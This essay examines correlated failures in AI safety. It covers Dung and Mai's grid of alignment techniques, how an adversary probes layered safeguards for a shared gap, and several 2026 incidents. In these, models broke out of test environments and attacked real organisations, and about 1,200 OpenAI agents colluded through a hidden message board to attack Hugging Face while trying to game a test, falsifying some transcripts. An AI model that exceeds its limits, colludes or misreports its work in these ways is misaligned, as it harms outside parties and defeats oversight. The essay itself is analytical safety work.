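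Models' errors are also correlated on questions without fixed options, where answer letters cannot be the cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports on 15 small models that estimated unfamiliar quantities. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its errors were practically independent, as in the earlier experiments with repeated attempts. But across questions, the average errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.83, or 0.6 to 0.7 after adjusting for the size of the quantity. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. Averaging more answers from one model would therefore cancel its random errors but leave the error it shares with other models.

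Two different kinds of judge may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even when their instructions warned them against the overly literal reading that might have caused those errors. The data could not show whether the cause was literal reading, shared training, unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human graders. Yang's rules differ much more from a language model, since they only match patterns in text. That probably makes them less likely to miss the same actions as the judges, but it also explains why they miss so many actions that nobody anticipated.

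## Seven alignment techniques and the failures they share

Rules and judges check the actions of a trained agent. Alignment techniques are applied earlier, to make the model behave as people intend. No alignment technique is reliable enough to use alone, so several developers and researchers propose combining many imperfect ones instead of waiting for one that is guaranteed to work.

OpenAI, for example, thinks it likely that no single measure will make AI safe. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* lists defence in depth among the company's principles, drawing on the layered approaches used in aerospace, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists four kinds of defence: model alignment, sandboxing (running a model in a closed environment), blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for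 long tasks after incidents with it, and rebuilt the safety system around defence in depth. Dung and Mai also cite Google DeepMind, which appeals to defence in depth against misuse, and the researcher Neel Nanda, who sees interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, as one layer among several.

Some layers lie outside the developer's control. If a model helps someone design a dangerous virus, a company that makes DNA to order can still refuse to make it. But governments have done little to prescribe which layers developers should use. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio et al., 2025) says that the few governance frameworks for general-purpose AI focus largely on transparency and risk assessment.

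The main argument for layers is that no single reliable method is available. Dung and Mai quote the finding, from an earlier edition of the same report, that "no current method can reliably prevent even overtly unsafe outputs". They add that even a mathematical proof of safety might not be enough, because its definition of safety could be too narrow or the proven system could perform too poorly for anyone to use.

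OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that matching their rigor will be hard. A safety case that relies on several techniques would also have to show how likely they are to fail together.

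### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, address this question by comparing seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another model gives the ratings, following principles that people have written down.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
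- **Debate:** two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a human judge picks the winner.
- **Iterated distillation and amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker models can do. A stronger model learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthen or suppress them.
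- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions, stating how uncertain it is, but does not act in the world to pursue goals.

They then ask whether each technique could fail under each of seven conditions:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay what the technique costs, usually in lost performance. Dung and Mai call this cost a safety tax.
- **Capability:** AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps.
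- **Deception:** models learn early in their development to pretend that they share human goals.
- **Collusion:** models that should be checking one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Betley and colleagues produced this effect by training models to write insecure code.
- **Evaluation:** judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
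- **Generalisation:** a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The grid gives Dung and Mai's verdicts. "Fails" means that the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure, and "holds" means that it doesn't.

| | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
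| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

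Human feedback holds under the cost condition because it also makes a model more helpful, so developers have a commercial reason to use it anyway. It fails under the capability condition because people can only reward what they can recognise. If a model makes a false claim that is too advanced for its raters to check, they may reward it because it sounds convincing.

Debate holds under deception because each model has a reason to expose the other's lies. Formal results show that honest strategies succeed under idealised assumptions. But this protection depends on the two models not colluding. If they collude, neither exposes the other, and the judge hears two versions of the same deception.

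Representation engineering fails under deception because developers apply it after the model already has its abilities, and a model that learned to deceive during earlier training may be able to evade the technique. It also fails under generalisation, because training a model against its own signs of dishonesty may teach it to deceive more effectively.

### Which techniques overlap

AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation fail under the same six conditions, and human feedback fails under five of them. Dung and Mai attribute this to the techniques' shared training process. A model first learns to predict large amounts of text, then imitates good examples, and finally learns from ratings. Most of its abilities come from the first stage, and the alignment techniques only adjust what is already there. All three techniques also assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

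Scientist AI shares the fewest failures with the other techniques. It definitely shares a failure only with iterated amplification, since both are expensive. Dung and Mai regard these two as promising because they fail under few conditions, but doubt that private companies will pay for them while racing one another. They suggest publicly funded projects instead. They favour Scientist AI because it needs no human annotation and has no obvious limit on its performance. They also call for political action to make developers more willing to pay for safety.

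Their second recommendation is to combine debate with representation engineering. Generalisation is the only condition in the grid under which both fail. It is still an open question whether debate works in practice, and whether adding a small amount of it to the usual training process would prevent early deception. The third recommendation is more research on generalisation, the condition under which six of the seven techniques fail.

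A grid of failures does not show which techniques can work together. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failures, so by the grid alone they would be a better pair. But Scientist AI needs a new design and a new training method, and Dung and Mai say that combining it with techniques made for present models would take substantial research. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to combine, but they fail under nearly the same conditions.

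Dung and Mai also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If models began to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a training method that makes resistance less likely. This protects only against failures that developers notice in time, so it would do little against a model that hides its intentions well.

### Judgements instead of measurements

Dung and Mai based the entries in the grid on their own judgement of the literature, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some entries rest on very little evidence. For example, the original study of emergent misalignment mainly used OpenAI's models, and the public does not know whether OpenAI trains those models with AI feedback. Dung and Mai still entered a failure for AI feedback, because it changes a model in much the same way as human feedback does.

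The grid also contradicts the paper's discussion in places. According to the discussion, iterated amplification may be prone to both deception and collusion, but in the grid it holds under both. The discussion also lists capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, which the grid marks as unclear. If the discussion is right, iterated amplification fails under four conditions instead of two and is no longer among the techniques with the fewest failures. Representation engineering, which fails under two, would then be a stronger candidate than the recommendations suggest.

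There is some experimental evidence that alignment techniques can fail together. Dung and Mai cite work by Hubinger and colleagues on models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave whenever it appears in a prompt. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training on hostile inputs did not remove the backdoor, even in combination. But the researchers had planted it themselves, so the result is only weak evidence of how often such a shared failure would arise by accident.

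The grid is also limited to techniques that shape the model through training or design. It leaves out monitoring, hostile testing and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising because they work so differently. It therefore covers only model alignment, one of the four kinds of defence in OpenAI's 2026 list. We can't infer from the overlap between human and AI feedback whether a sandbox would fail at the same time, and the measured joint failures of rules and judges concern checks that the grid leaves out.

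### One shared condition with a 10% chance

Counting shared failures also gives every condition the same weight, although one of them could account for most of the risk. Here is an invented example. Suppose that models have a 10% chance of becoming deceptive early in training, and that every technique in a set then fails. Otherwise, each technique fails independently with probability 0.1. The probability that all k of them fail is

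P(all fail) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1^k

As in the beta-factor model, only the term for independent failures shrinks as k grows. The table also shows the result if deception raises each technique's failure probability to only 0.5, with failures still independent given whether the model is deceptive.

| Number of techniques | No shared condition | Deception makes every technique fail | Deception raises each failure probability to 0.5 |
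|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.109 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.100 | 0.0001 |

If deception defeats every technique, using more of them cannot bring the risk below 10%. Adding one technique that deception doesn't affect, and that fails half the time for unrelated reasons, would cut the risk to 5%. This supports Dung and Mai's advice that research should often favour a technique with different failures over a more reliable one with the same failures.

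The last column is much less alarming than the one before it, but the grid does not show the difference. Dung and Mai define a failure condition as one that creates a non-negligible chance of failure, so "fails" could mean a 5% chance of failure or a 100% chance. Two techniques that share a condition may still protect well together if each has a fair chance of working when the condition arises.

A ranking of the techniques can also reverse if some conditions are more likely than others. Suppose that deception has a 10% chance and each of the other six conditions a 1% chance, all independent, and that "fails" means certain failure. Representation engineering, which fails under deception and generalisation, then has about an 11% chance of failing. Debate, which definitely fails under five conditions, has about a 5% chance, because deception isn't one of them.

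The conditions are probably not independent either. A sudden jump in capability could make answers harder to evaluate and deception harder to detect, and could enable models to collude. Dung and Mai recommend pairing debate, which fails under the capability condition but holds under deception, with representation engineering, which does the reverse. One still works when the other fails, unless both conditions arise together. If each condition has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If they arise only together, because the same jump in capability causes both, it is 10%, and the second technique adds no protection.

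Cost interacts with the other conditions in a similar way. Developers who won't pay for safety will drop Scientist AI and iterated amplification, and perhaps debate. The other four techniques all fail under deception, according to the grid. So commercial pressure is most likely to eliminate the techniques whose failures differ most from those of the others.

### An opponent who looks for the common gap

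Some critics think this whole approach is mistaken for powerful AI because it borrows from fields where the hazards, such as a tsunami that floods every generator, are not deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards. A person who wants to misuse a model, or a capable model with goals of its own, can look for an action that every layer misses. Failures that rarely coincide in ordinary use will then coincide because that person or model has deliberately caused them.

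To see the force of this objection, suppose that each of three layers independently misses a tenth of all attacks. One attack in a thousand then gets through, and an attacker who tries 5,000 different attacks at random has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If the layers all missed the same attacks, one in ten would get through, and she would have about the same chance after 50 attempts. Independent layers therefore require her to make a hundred times as many attempts, but she is still almost certain to get in if she can make that many.

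The attacker needs far fewer attempts if she learns which layer stopped her. Suppose an attack has three parts, each aimed at one layer, and she can change one part without affecting the others. She can then defeat the layers one at a time, in about ten attempts each, which takes about 30 attempts on average instead of 1,000.

An opponent may also be able to choose the condition under which the techniques must work. Dung and Mai note that someone could cause emergent misalignment on purpose, and four of their seven techniques fail under it. A condition with a 10% chance of arising by accident might be close to certain if an opponent wants it and has the access to create it. Dung and Mai's deception and collusion conditions allow for a model that works against its developers, but their grid covers one condition at a time, and an opponent would look for the most damaging combination.

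One reply is that the opponent may not know every layer, and cannot find out by trial and error without risking discovery. In the example with three layers, suppose that each failed attempt has a 1% chance of alerting the developer, who then locks the attacker out for good. With independent layers, the chance that she succeeds before this happens is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) = 0.09

If the layers all miss the same attacks, it is 92%. The race between success and discovery follows the same rule as the race between war and permanent peace in Hellman's remedy. So correlation still matters a great deal against an intelligent opponent if her attempts are limited, but it has to be measured on the attacks she would try.

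How well this reply works depends on how much the opponent can learn in private. Developers publish general descriptions of their safeguards, and a future model may have read them during training. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can experiment with it on her own computer without setting off an alarm, and can retrain it to remove its built-in safeguards. She may also find weaknesses that carry over to similar closed models.

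A second reply is that layers with different mechanisms make a gap shared by all of them harder to find. A sentence that gets past one language model may well get past another, but it does not open a blocked network connection. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, recommends that layers rely on partly independent observations, models and authority. Then one corrupted sensor or false belief cannot defeat them all, and an attacker has to corrupt several things at once.

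If the opponent is the model itself, some layers also weaken it. Limits on its memory or computing power reduce the effort it can put into defeating the other layers. They also make it less useful, so they add their own safety tax.

Computer security has always faced intelligent opponents, and its practitioners still use overlapping protections and hire attackers to test them. OpenAI says it tests its safeguards both individually and end to end, with outside testers taking part. Only an end-to-end test in which the testers may adapt to every layer measures how often the layers fail together against an opponent. Testers who get through have found a gap that all the layers share, but if they fail, a more capable opponent or one with more time might still find one.

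## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and failures that arrive together

Several of the largest AI developers use the same outside tester, Irregular, a security firm founded in Tel Aviv in 2023. Irregular runs simulated cyberattacks to test what new models can do before release. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model had gone beyond one of these simulations and gained access to real organisations' systems.

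### Four companies and one contractor

In a typical test of this kind, a model has to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic and OpenAI told their models they had no access to the internet, but the models could reach it. The models mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

| Company | Disclosure in 2026 | Models | Outside organisations reached | Company's explanation |
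|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | 3 | A misunderstanding with Irregular left internet access on |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Not named | 1 | A misconfigured test environment gave internet access |
| Meta | 5 August | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1 | A misconfiguration by Irregular gave internet access |
| Google | 18 September | Gemini | 3 | The model thought the websites were within the scope of its test |

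Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario and says the later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" from Anthropic's. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain. In a handful of runs, models mistook that domain for part of the test and attacked it. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same" issue, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The firm said Google's case involved the same issue, according to Varghese and Cai's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

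A matching company name explains only some of the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed reached a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the matching name and reached the same organisation. The other two came from different scenarios, and the name played no part in either. Only one of Google's three cases began with a matching name, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. In the other two, web searches for the fictional company led the model to other organisations.

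The incidents had two shared causes. The broader one was the open internet connection, which was common to the tests at every company whose account gives a technical cause. Irregular attributes most of the issues to internet access controls. The name contributed to only some of these runs. Closing the connection would have prevented all six of Anthropic's affected runs, while choosing a different name would have prevented four.

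All these accounts come from companies with something to lose. Irregular looks better if there was only one fault, which it has already corrected, and its customers look better if the fault was Irregular's. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of any customer's systems. Woodward, a professor quoted by The Record, thought this was probably true as intended but potentially misleading, because the models had entered the systems of organisations that were not customers. Anthropic was more willing to share the blame. It said either side could have helped by checking every internet path beforehand, watching the logs in real time or reading the transcripts more thoroughly.

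None of those three safeguards was in place or working well enough, and both companies relied on the same false belief that the connection was closed. Anthropic had also switched off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its released models, because the tests were meant to measure what a model can do without them. Anthropic says these would have blocked the behaviour. Removing them was safe only if the test environment was closed, so the whole arrangement depended on one condition that nobody had checked.

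### The case for separate causes

Other incidents that summer had little to do with Irregular. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test in OpenAI's own environment. ComplexDiscovery adds a case involving the Kimi model, which a different firm was testing, and concludes that the common thread is "narrower than it initially appears". It also cites an alert in which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler identified three failure modes in the disclosures and warned that confusing them could lead organisations to the wrong remedy.

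Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrate the difference. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. The agents knew which simulated networks they could attack, but nobody had told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the intended limits, two involving an OpenAI model and 17 involving another company's.

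Closing the internet connection would have prevented the incidents at Irregular. At AISI, it would have defeated the purpose of the test, so clearer limits and better monitoring were the more useful remedies. Closing the connection would not have been enough in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's environment was supposed to be closed and the agents found an unknown flaw that let them out. Lowenstein Sandler's warning is sound, because treating the incidents as one would exaggerate how much a single repair could achieve.

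The disclosures also make the incidents look more connected than they were, because one report influenced the next and the reports clustered more than the incidents had. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece by an executive at an IT company, argues that once one company went public, the others came under pressure to do so too. That fits the record. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, but both became public only after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Anthropic began its review because of that disclosure.

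Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in an earlier alert that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". Later disclosures have strengthened the case for a limited pattern. The four companies' incidents at Irregular are strong evidence that separate developers can share a hidden weakness through a contractor, but weak evidence about how often models would break out of environments with different faults.

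### 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated

In the Hugging Face attack, the dependence was between agents of one company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the attack for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

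OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. Some discovered that they could leave messages for one another through shared infrastructure. More than 50 agents found the main message board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about five days after the board began, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

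Those 700 decisions were far from independent. Of 533 agents that were already using the board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined. Suppose OpenAI had launched 20,000 agents in all, so that the 700 attackers were 3.5% of the total. If every agent had joined independently with that probability, about 19 of the 533 would have taken part, with a standard deviation of about 4, whereas at least 480 actually did.

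Some of this difference existed before the agents exchanged any messages. The agents that found the board were usually looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task that OpenAI had unintentionally given them, and many ran on the same model. These shared conditions made each agent more likely to join, even without encouragement from the others. Agents then influenced each other directly by assigning work through messages. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it.

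The data cannot show how much each mechanism contributed, because Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that found the board, without comparing them to agents that had similar tasks but never found it. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the agents under investigation had falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts. The counts are approximate, but errors of this size would not explain the difference between 480 and 19.

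A common cause may also have helped to end the attack. Many of the runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified. The investigators do not know why. Activity then fell sharply, probably in part because the agents had found nothing useful at Hugging Face.

A rate per agent is a poor way to describe such an event. If 700 out of 20,000 agents attack an outside company, the rate is 3.5%, but the next test with 20,000 agents won't necessarily produce about 700 attackers. There may be none if the agents cannot communicate, or thousands if they can.

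### Ten failures a day on average

If 10,000 copies of an AI system each have a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001, or 10 a day. This average doesn't show whether failures are spread out or arrive together, because expected values add up whether or not the events are independent.

The spread around the average does depend on correlation. For n copies that each fail with probability p, with a correlation of rho between every pair,

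variance = np(1 - p)(1 + (n - 1)rho)

The formula comes from adding the variances of the individual copies and the covariances between them. Each copy's outcome is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so its variance is p(1 - p), and the n copies together contribute np(1 - p). Each of the n(n - 1) ordered pairs of copies contributes a covariance of rho × p(1 - p). Taking the common factor np(1 - p) out of the sum gives the formula.

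If the copies are independent, the variance is 9.99 and the standard deviation about 3. Most days have between 4 and 16 failures. A correlation of only 0.01 multiplies the variance by 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, and raises the standard deviation to about 32. With a correlation of 1, there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 copies fail and a 99.9% chance that none do, and the standard deviation is 316.

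The average and the standard deviation together do not fully describe the danger. The table includes two different cases with a correlation of 0.01. In one, 9.1% of days are bad days on which each copy has a 1.1% chance of failing, and nothing fails on the other days. In the other, a single event disables every copy on one day in 100,000, and on all other days the copies fail independently at just under the usual rate.

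| Dependence between copies | Average failures | Standard deviation | Chance of no failures | Chance that all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| Correlation 0.01, from bad days | 10 | 32 | 91% | almost 0 |
| Correlation 0.01, from one rare event | 10 | 32 | 0.005% | 0.001% |
| Correlation 1 | 10 | 316 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An operator in the second row would have a bad day roughly every eleven days, with about 110 failures, and would soon learn to prepare for them. In the third row, the number of failures would look the same as with independent copies for about 270 years on average, and then every copy would fail on the same day.

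### A separate cause and a separate rate

Catastrophic correlation occurs when a common cause makes so many systems or safeguards fail at once that the failures overwhelm recovery. Making each system more reliable may not prevent this. In the third row of the table, ordinary failures and total failure have different causes, which occur at separate rates. Halving the ordinary failure rate would cut the average from 10 failures a day to about 5, but leave the chance of total failure at one in 100,000.

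The incidents at Irregular had this structure. Models attacked real systems in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, and Anthropic found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. These figures measure how often a model took an open path to a real target. They don't measure how often a contractor leaves such a path open, and counting more runs in the same environment wouldn't measure that either.

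Sometimes, however, a widespread failure begins as an ordinary one and spreads. If each failure causes 0.5 further failures on average, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total. If each causes 0.9, the average total is ten, and if each causes more than one, the failure may spread through the whole population. When failures spread this way, preventing initial failures also reduces the chance of a very large one. The agents' message board was closer to this kind of failure, since one agent started it and others made it larger.

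Catastrophic correlation is therefore a separate failure mode when the shared cause, such as a power cut or an open network, comes from outside the individual systems. When failures spread from one system to another, it is a later stage of ordinary failure, though the number of connections between systems may still matter more than the reliability of each system.

### Warnings before the large failure

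A cause that affects every copy can produce a large accident without the smaller ones people often expect to come first. When copies fail independently, large numbers of failures usually follow a gradual increase, because the failure rate has to rise first. If the correlation is 1, either every copy fails or none does, so the first failure involves all of them.

A clean record is much less reassuring when copies fail together. Suppose 10,000 copies have run for 1,000 days without a failure. If the copies fail independently, that is 10 million trials, which limits the daily failure probability of each copy to 0.00003% with 95% confidence. If all the copies have the same outcome each day, there have been only 1,000 trials, and the limit is 0.3%. Such a fleet would have a 37% chance of this record even if its true daily failure probability were 0.1%.

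The 2026 incidents had precursors. OpenAI later said in a presentation that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in its training since May. In Irregular's tests, models had reached real organisations months before anyone noticed. These events were hard to recognise. Irregular explains that the logs of a cyberattack test are full of behaviour that would look suspicious anywhere else, and that its incidents usually began after hundreds of steps.

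Small failures can precede a large one, because a common cause can act on only a few copies at first, as the open connection did. A developer who looks only for a rise in the average failure rate could miss the warning, because six affected runs in 141,006 barely change the average. Looking for what the affected runs have in common is more useful. Four of Anthropic's six had reached the same organisation, which would be unlikely if the runs had failed for unrelated reasons.

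### More tests and more copies

If every copy has the same fault, testing ten copies in the same conditions repeats one test ten times. When the correlation is smaller, extra copies add information, but only up to a limit, as with the panel of nine language-model judges. Testing 10,000 copies with a correlation of 0.01 estimates the average failure rate about as precisely as testing 99 independent copies, and testing a million is still slightly less precise than testing 100 independent ones.

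More runs can still help find a shared fault that shows up only occasionally. At the rate in Anthropic's review, 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including an affected one, while 141,006 had a 99.8% chance. The extra runs helped because each model chose its own path through the test, so each run was another chance for a model to use the open connection. Even ten thousand runs in a properly closed environment would not have shown what the models would do in an open one, which a tester can learn only by varying the conditions.

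Extra copies don't protect against a cause that disables all of them, just as adding generators of the same design does little once the beta factor sets the limit. More copies do at least make scattered failures less likely to interrupt the service if the copies back one another up. But when each copy serves a different customer, adding copies makes a shared failure worse, because doubling the copies doubles the number of customers who lose service at the same time.

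Using different systems is a better remedy, but only if they differ in whatever would make them fail together. Language models from different companies often make the same errors of judgement, and models from four companies all went beyond the limits of tests run by Irregular. Their diversity offered little protection because the environment was the same. It still helped somewhat, because the models behaved differently once there were signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack, Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and Anthropic's newest research model stopped. A Google executive said that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled experiment on its three models, so newer models may not generally be safer in this situation.

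### A repair team for twenty failures a day

A recovery plan has to cover the worst day as well as the average one. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an AI agent and can repair 20 a day. If failures are independent and average 10 a day, more than 20 copies fail on only 0.16% of days. On those days the excess averages fewer than two copies, which the team can repair the next day.

If all the copies fail together on 0.1% of days, the team is overwhelmed slightly less often. But when it is, it has 10,000 repairs to make, which takes 500 days. A manager who looks only at how often the team is overwhelmed will conclude that the second company is better prepared.

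A failure that disables many copies at once could do less total damage than scattered failures, because a shared fault may need only one repair. If a faulty program disables 10,000 copies, correcting it could restore all of them within an hour, with 10,000 hours of service lost. If 10 copies instead failed each day for 1,000 days, and each took a technician a day to repair, 240,000 hours would be lost. However, an hour without any copies may be worse for a hospital than many days with 10 missing.

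This reply fits the incidents at Irregular quite well. The firm disabled the affected test, reviewed the logs and says it had resolved the issue before Anthropic's disclosure. The four companies did not each need a separate repair. OpenAI also reports that AISI contained its incidents within about an hour of detecting them.

But a central repair is fast only once someone has found the fault. AISI's tests had been running for about three days when the fault was found, and Anthropic's earliest incident had gone unnoticed since April. Correcting the cause also doesn't undo its effects. Irregular could close one environment, but the outside organisations still had to examine their own systems. Neither of the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed the activity.

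The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 is an example on a much larger scale. The security company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half. The corrected version was available through the same channel as the faulty one, but the crash had left many computers unable to download it, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

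Sending updates to a small group first reduces this danger, because a bad update then affects only that group, but it also delays urgent repairs for everyone else. A company therefore has to weigh the need to fix a known fault quickly against the risk of introducing a new one.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. It covers shutting down undesired activity, then checking and strengthening containment before agents resume work. For a shared fault, this could mean stopping every agent that has it. Stopping them during a test would delay the work. If hospitals, banks and power companies relied on the same agents, stopping them all would itself be a simultaneous failure, but leaving them running might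 be worse.

### Christiano's correlated automation failure

Such dependence is central to an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he describes how society could become unable to recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop working as intended at about the same time.

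He argues that when developers select systems that perform well, some of these may seek influence, since behaving well is a good way to gain it. Such systems have a reason to keep behaving well as long as people can correct or replace them. That reason disappears once people depend on automation too heavily to recover if much of it failed. The systems do not need to agree on a plan, because similar training gives them similar reasons to change their behaviour when the situation changes.

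Christiano expects the failure to come during a period of vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his account, the initial shock makes a few systems fail. Their failures make conditions less like those in which the other systems were trained, so more of them fail, and frightened people make further mistakes. A shared condition makes many systems vulnerable, and each failure then makes others more likely. This combination is more dangerous than either mechanism alone because the shock doesn't have to reach every system directly.

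He also explains why warnings might not come. Protecting against such a failure would be expensive, and people may be unwilling to pay for it until they have seen a clear example. But if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one.

The incidents of 2026 count against a strong version of this last point. They were serious enough to be noticed and small enough to recover from, and they led Anthropic to review its tests and Irregular to change its own. Companies and governments have now had a warning, though they may not respond enough.

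These incidents are weaker evidence for the rest of Christiano's argument. Anthropic saw no sign in its affected runs that a model was pursuing a goal of its own. OpenAI's agents cooperated against their instructions, and many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they seem to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. There was no sign that they were waiting until people could no longer stop them. Still, more than 90% of the agents on the board joined within a short time, which shows how quickly similar agents can change course together when the opportunity arises.

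The most disputed part of the argument is whether training produces systems that seek influence and hide it. If it doesn't, the systems have no reason to change their behaviour when recovery becomes impossible. A cascade could still occur among systems that are only brittle, because they all work poorly in unfamiliar conditions and each failure makes conditions less familiar. But brittle systems are as likely to fail while people can still recover as afterwards, so we should expect more medium-sized failures first.

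The argument also assumes that people will give up their alternatives. If a hospital can return to paper records, or a power company can operate its network by hand, a simultaneous failure is harmful but temporary. Keeping those skills and staff costs money every year, though they may never be needed. Competitors who drop them will have lower costs, so the ability to recover could shrink even if no one decides to abandon it.

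### Insuring ten thousand losses at once

Insurers face the same problem. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies that use the same AI model, and each has a 0.1% chance of making a $1 million claim each year. The expected cost is $10 million a year, or $1,000 per company, however correlated the claims are.

If claims are independent, $21 million is enough to pay them in more than 99.9% of years. If one fault causes all the claims, that is also enough in 99.9% of years, because those years have no claims. In the other 0.1%, claims total $10 billion. With premiums of $1,000 per company, the insurer would have to save all of them for 1,000 years to pay that.

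Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon made the same distinction in a Financial Times (2025) article on insurers' retreat from AI cover. He said the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once. The article also reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities.

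Such exclusions are also available as standard wording. Verisk, which drafts policy forms that many American insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability insurance from January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest of them does not pay for injury or damage arising from generative AI, whether it affects one customer or thousands. This protects the insurer from correlated losses, but it also excludes scattered losses that insurance could easily handle.

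Cyber insurance offers a more precise alternative. Since 2021, Chubb has used policy wording that separates events affecting a single customer and its partners from "widespread events", which can affect many unrelated companies through the same software or supplier. Widespread events can have their own limits, deductibles and shares of the loss that the customer must bear, so a policy can fully cover scattered failures but only partly cover simultaneous ones. If each of the 10,000 companies had a $50,000 limit for widespread events, the insurer's worst year would cost it $500 million instead of $10 billion, and the customers would bear the other $9.5 billion.

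Insurers cover hurricanes and earthquakes, which can damage thousands of buildings at once, by spreading their policies over many regions and passing part of the risk to reinsurers, who insure insurers. A fault in an AI model could affect users in Florida and Japan on the same day, so an insurer would have to spread its policies over different models and suppliers instead. To do this, it must know which ones its customers use, including those they depend on through contractors. In the Irregular case, the customers did not understand their contractor's setup well enough to know that the internet connection was open.
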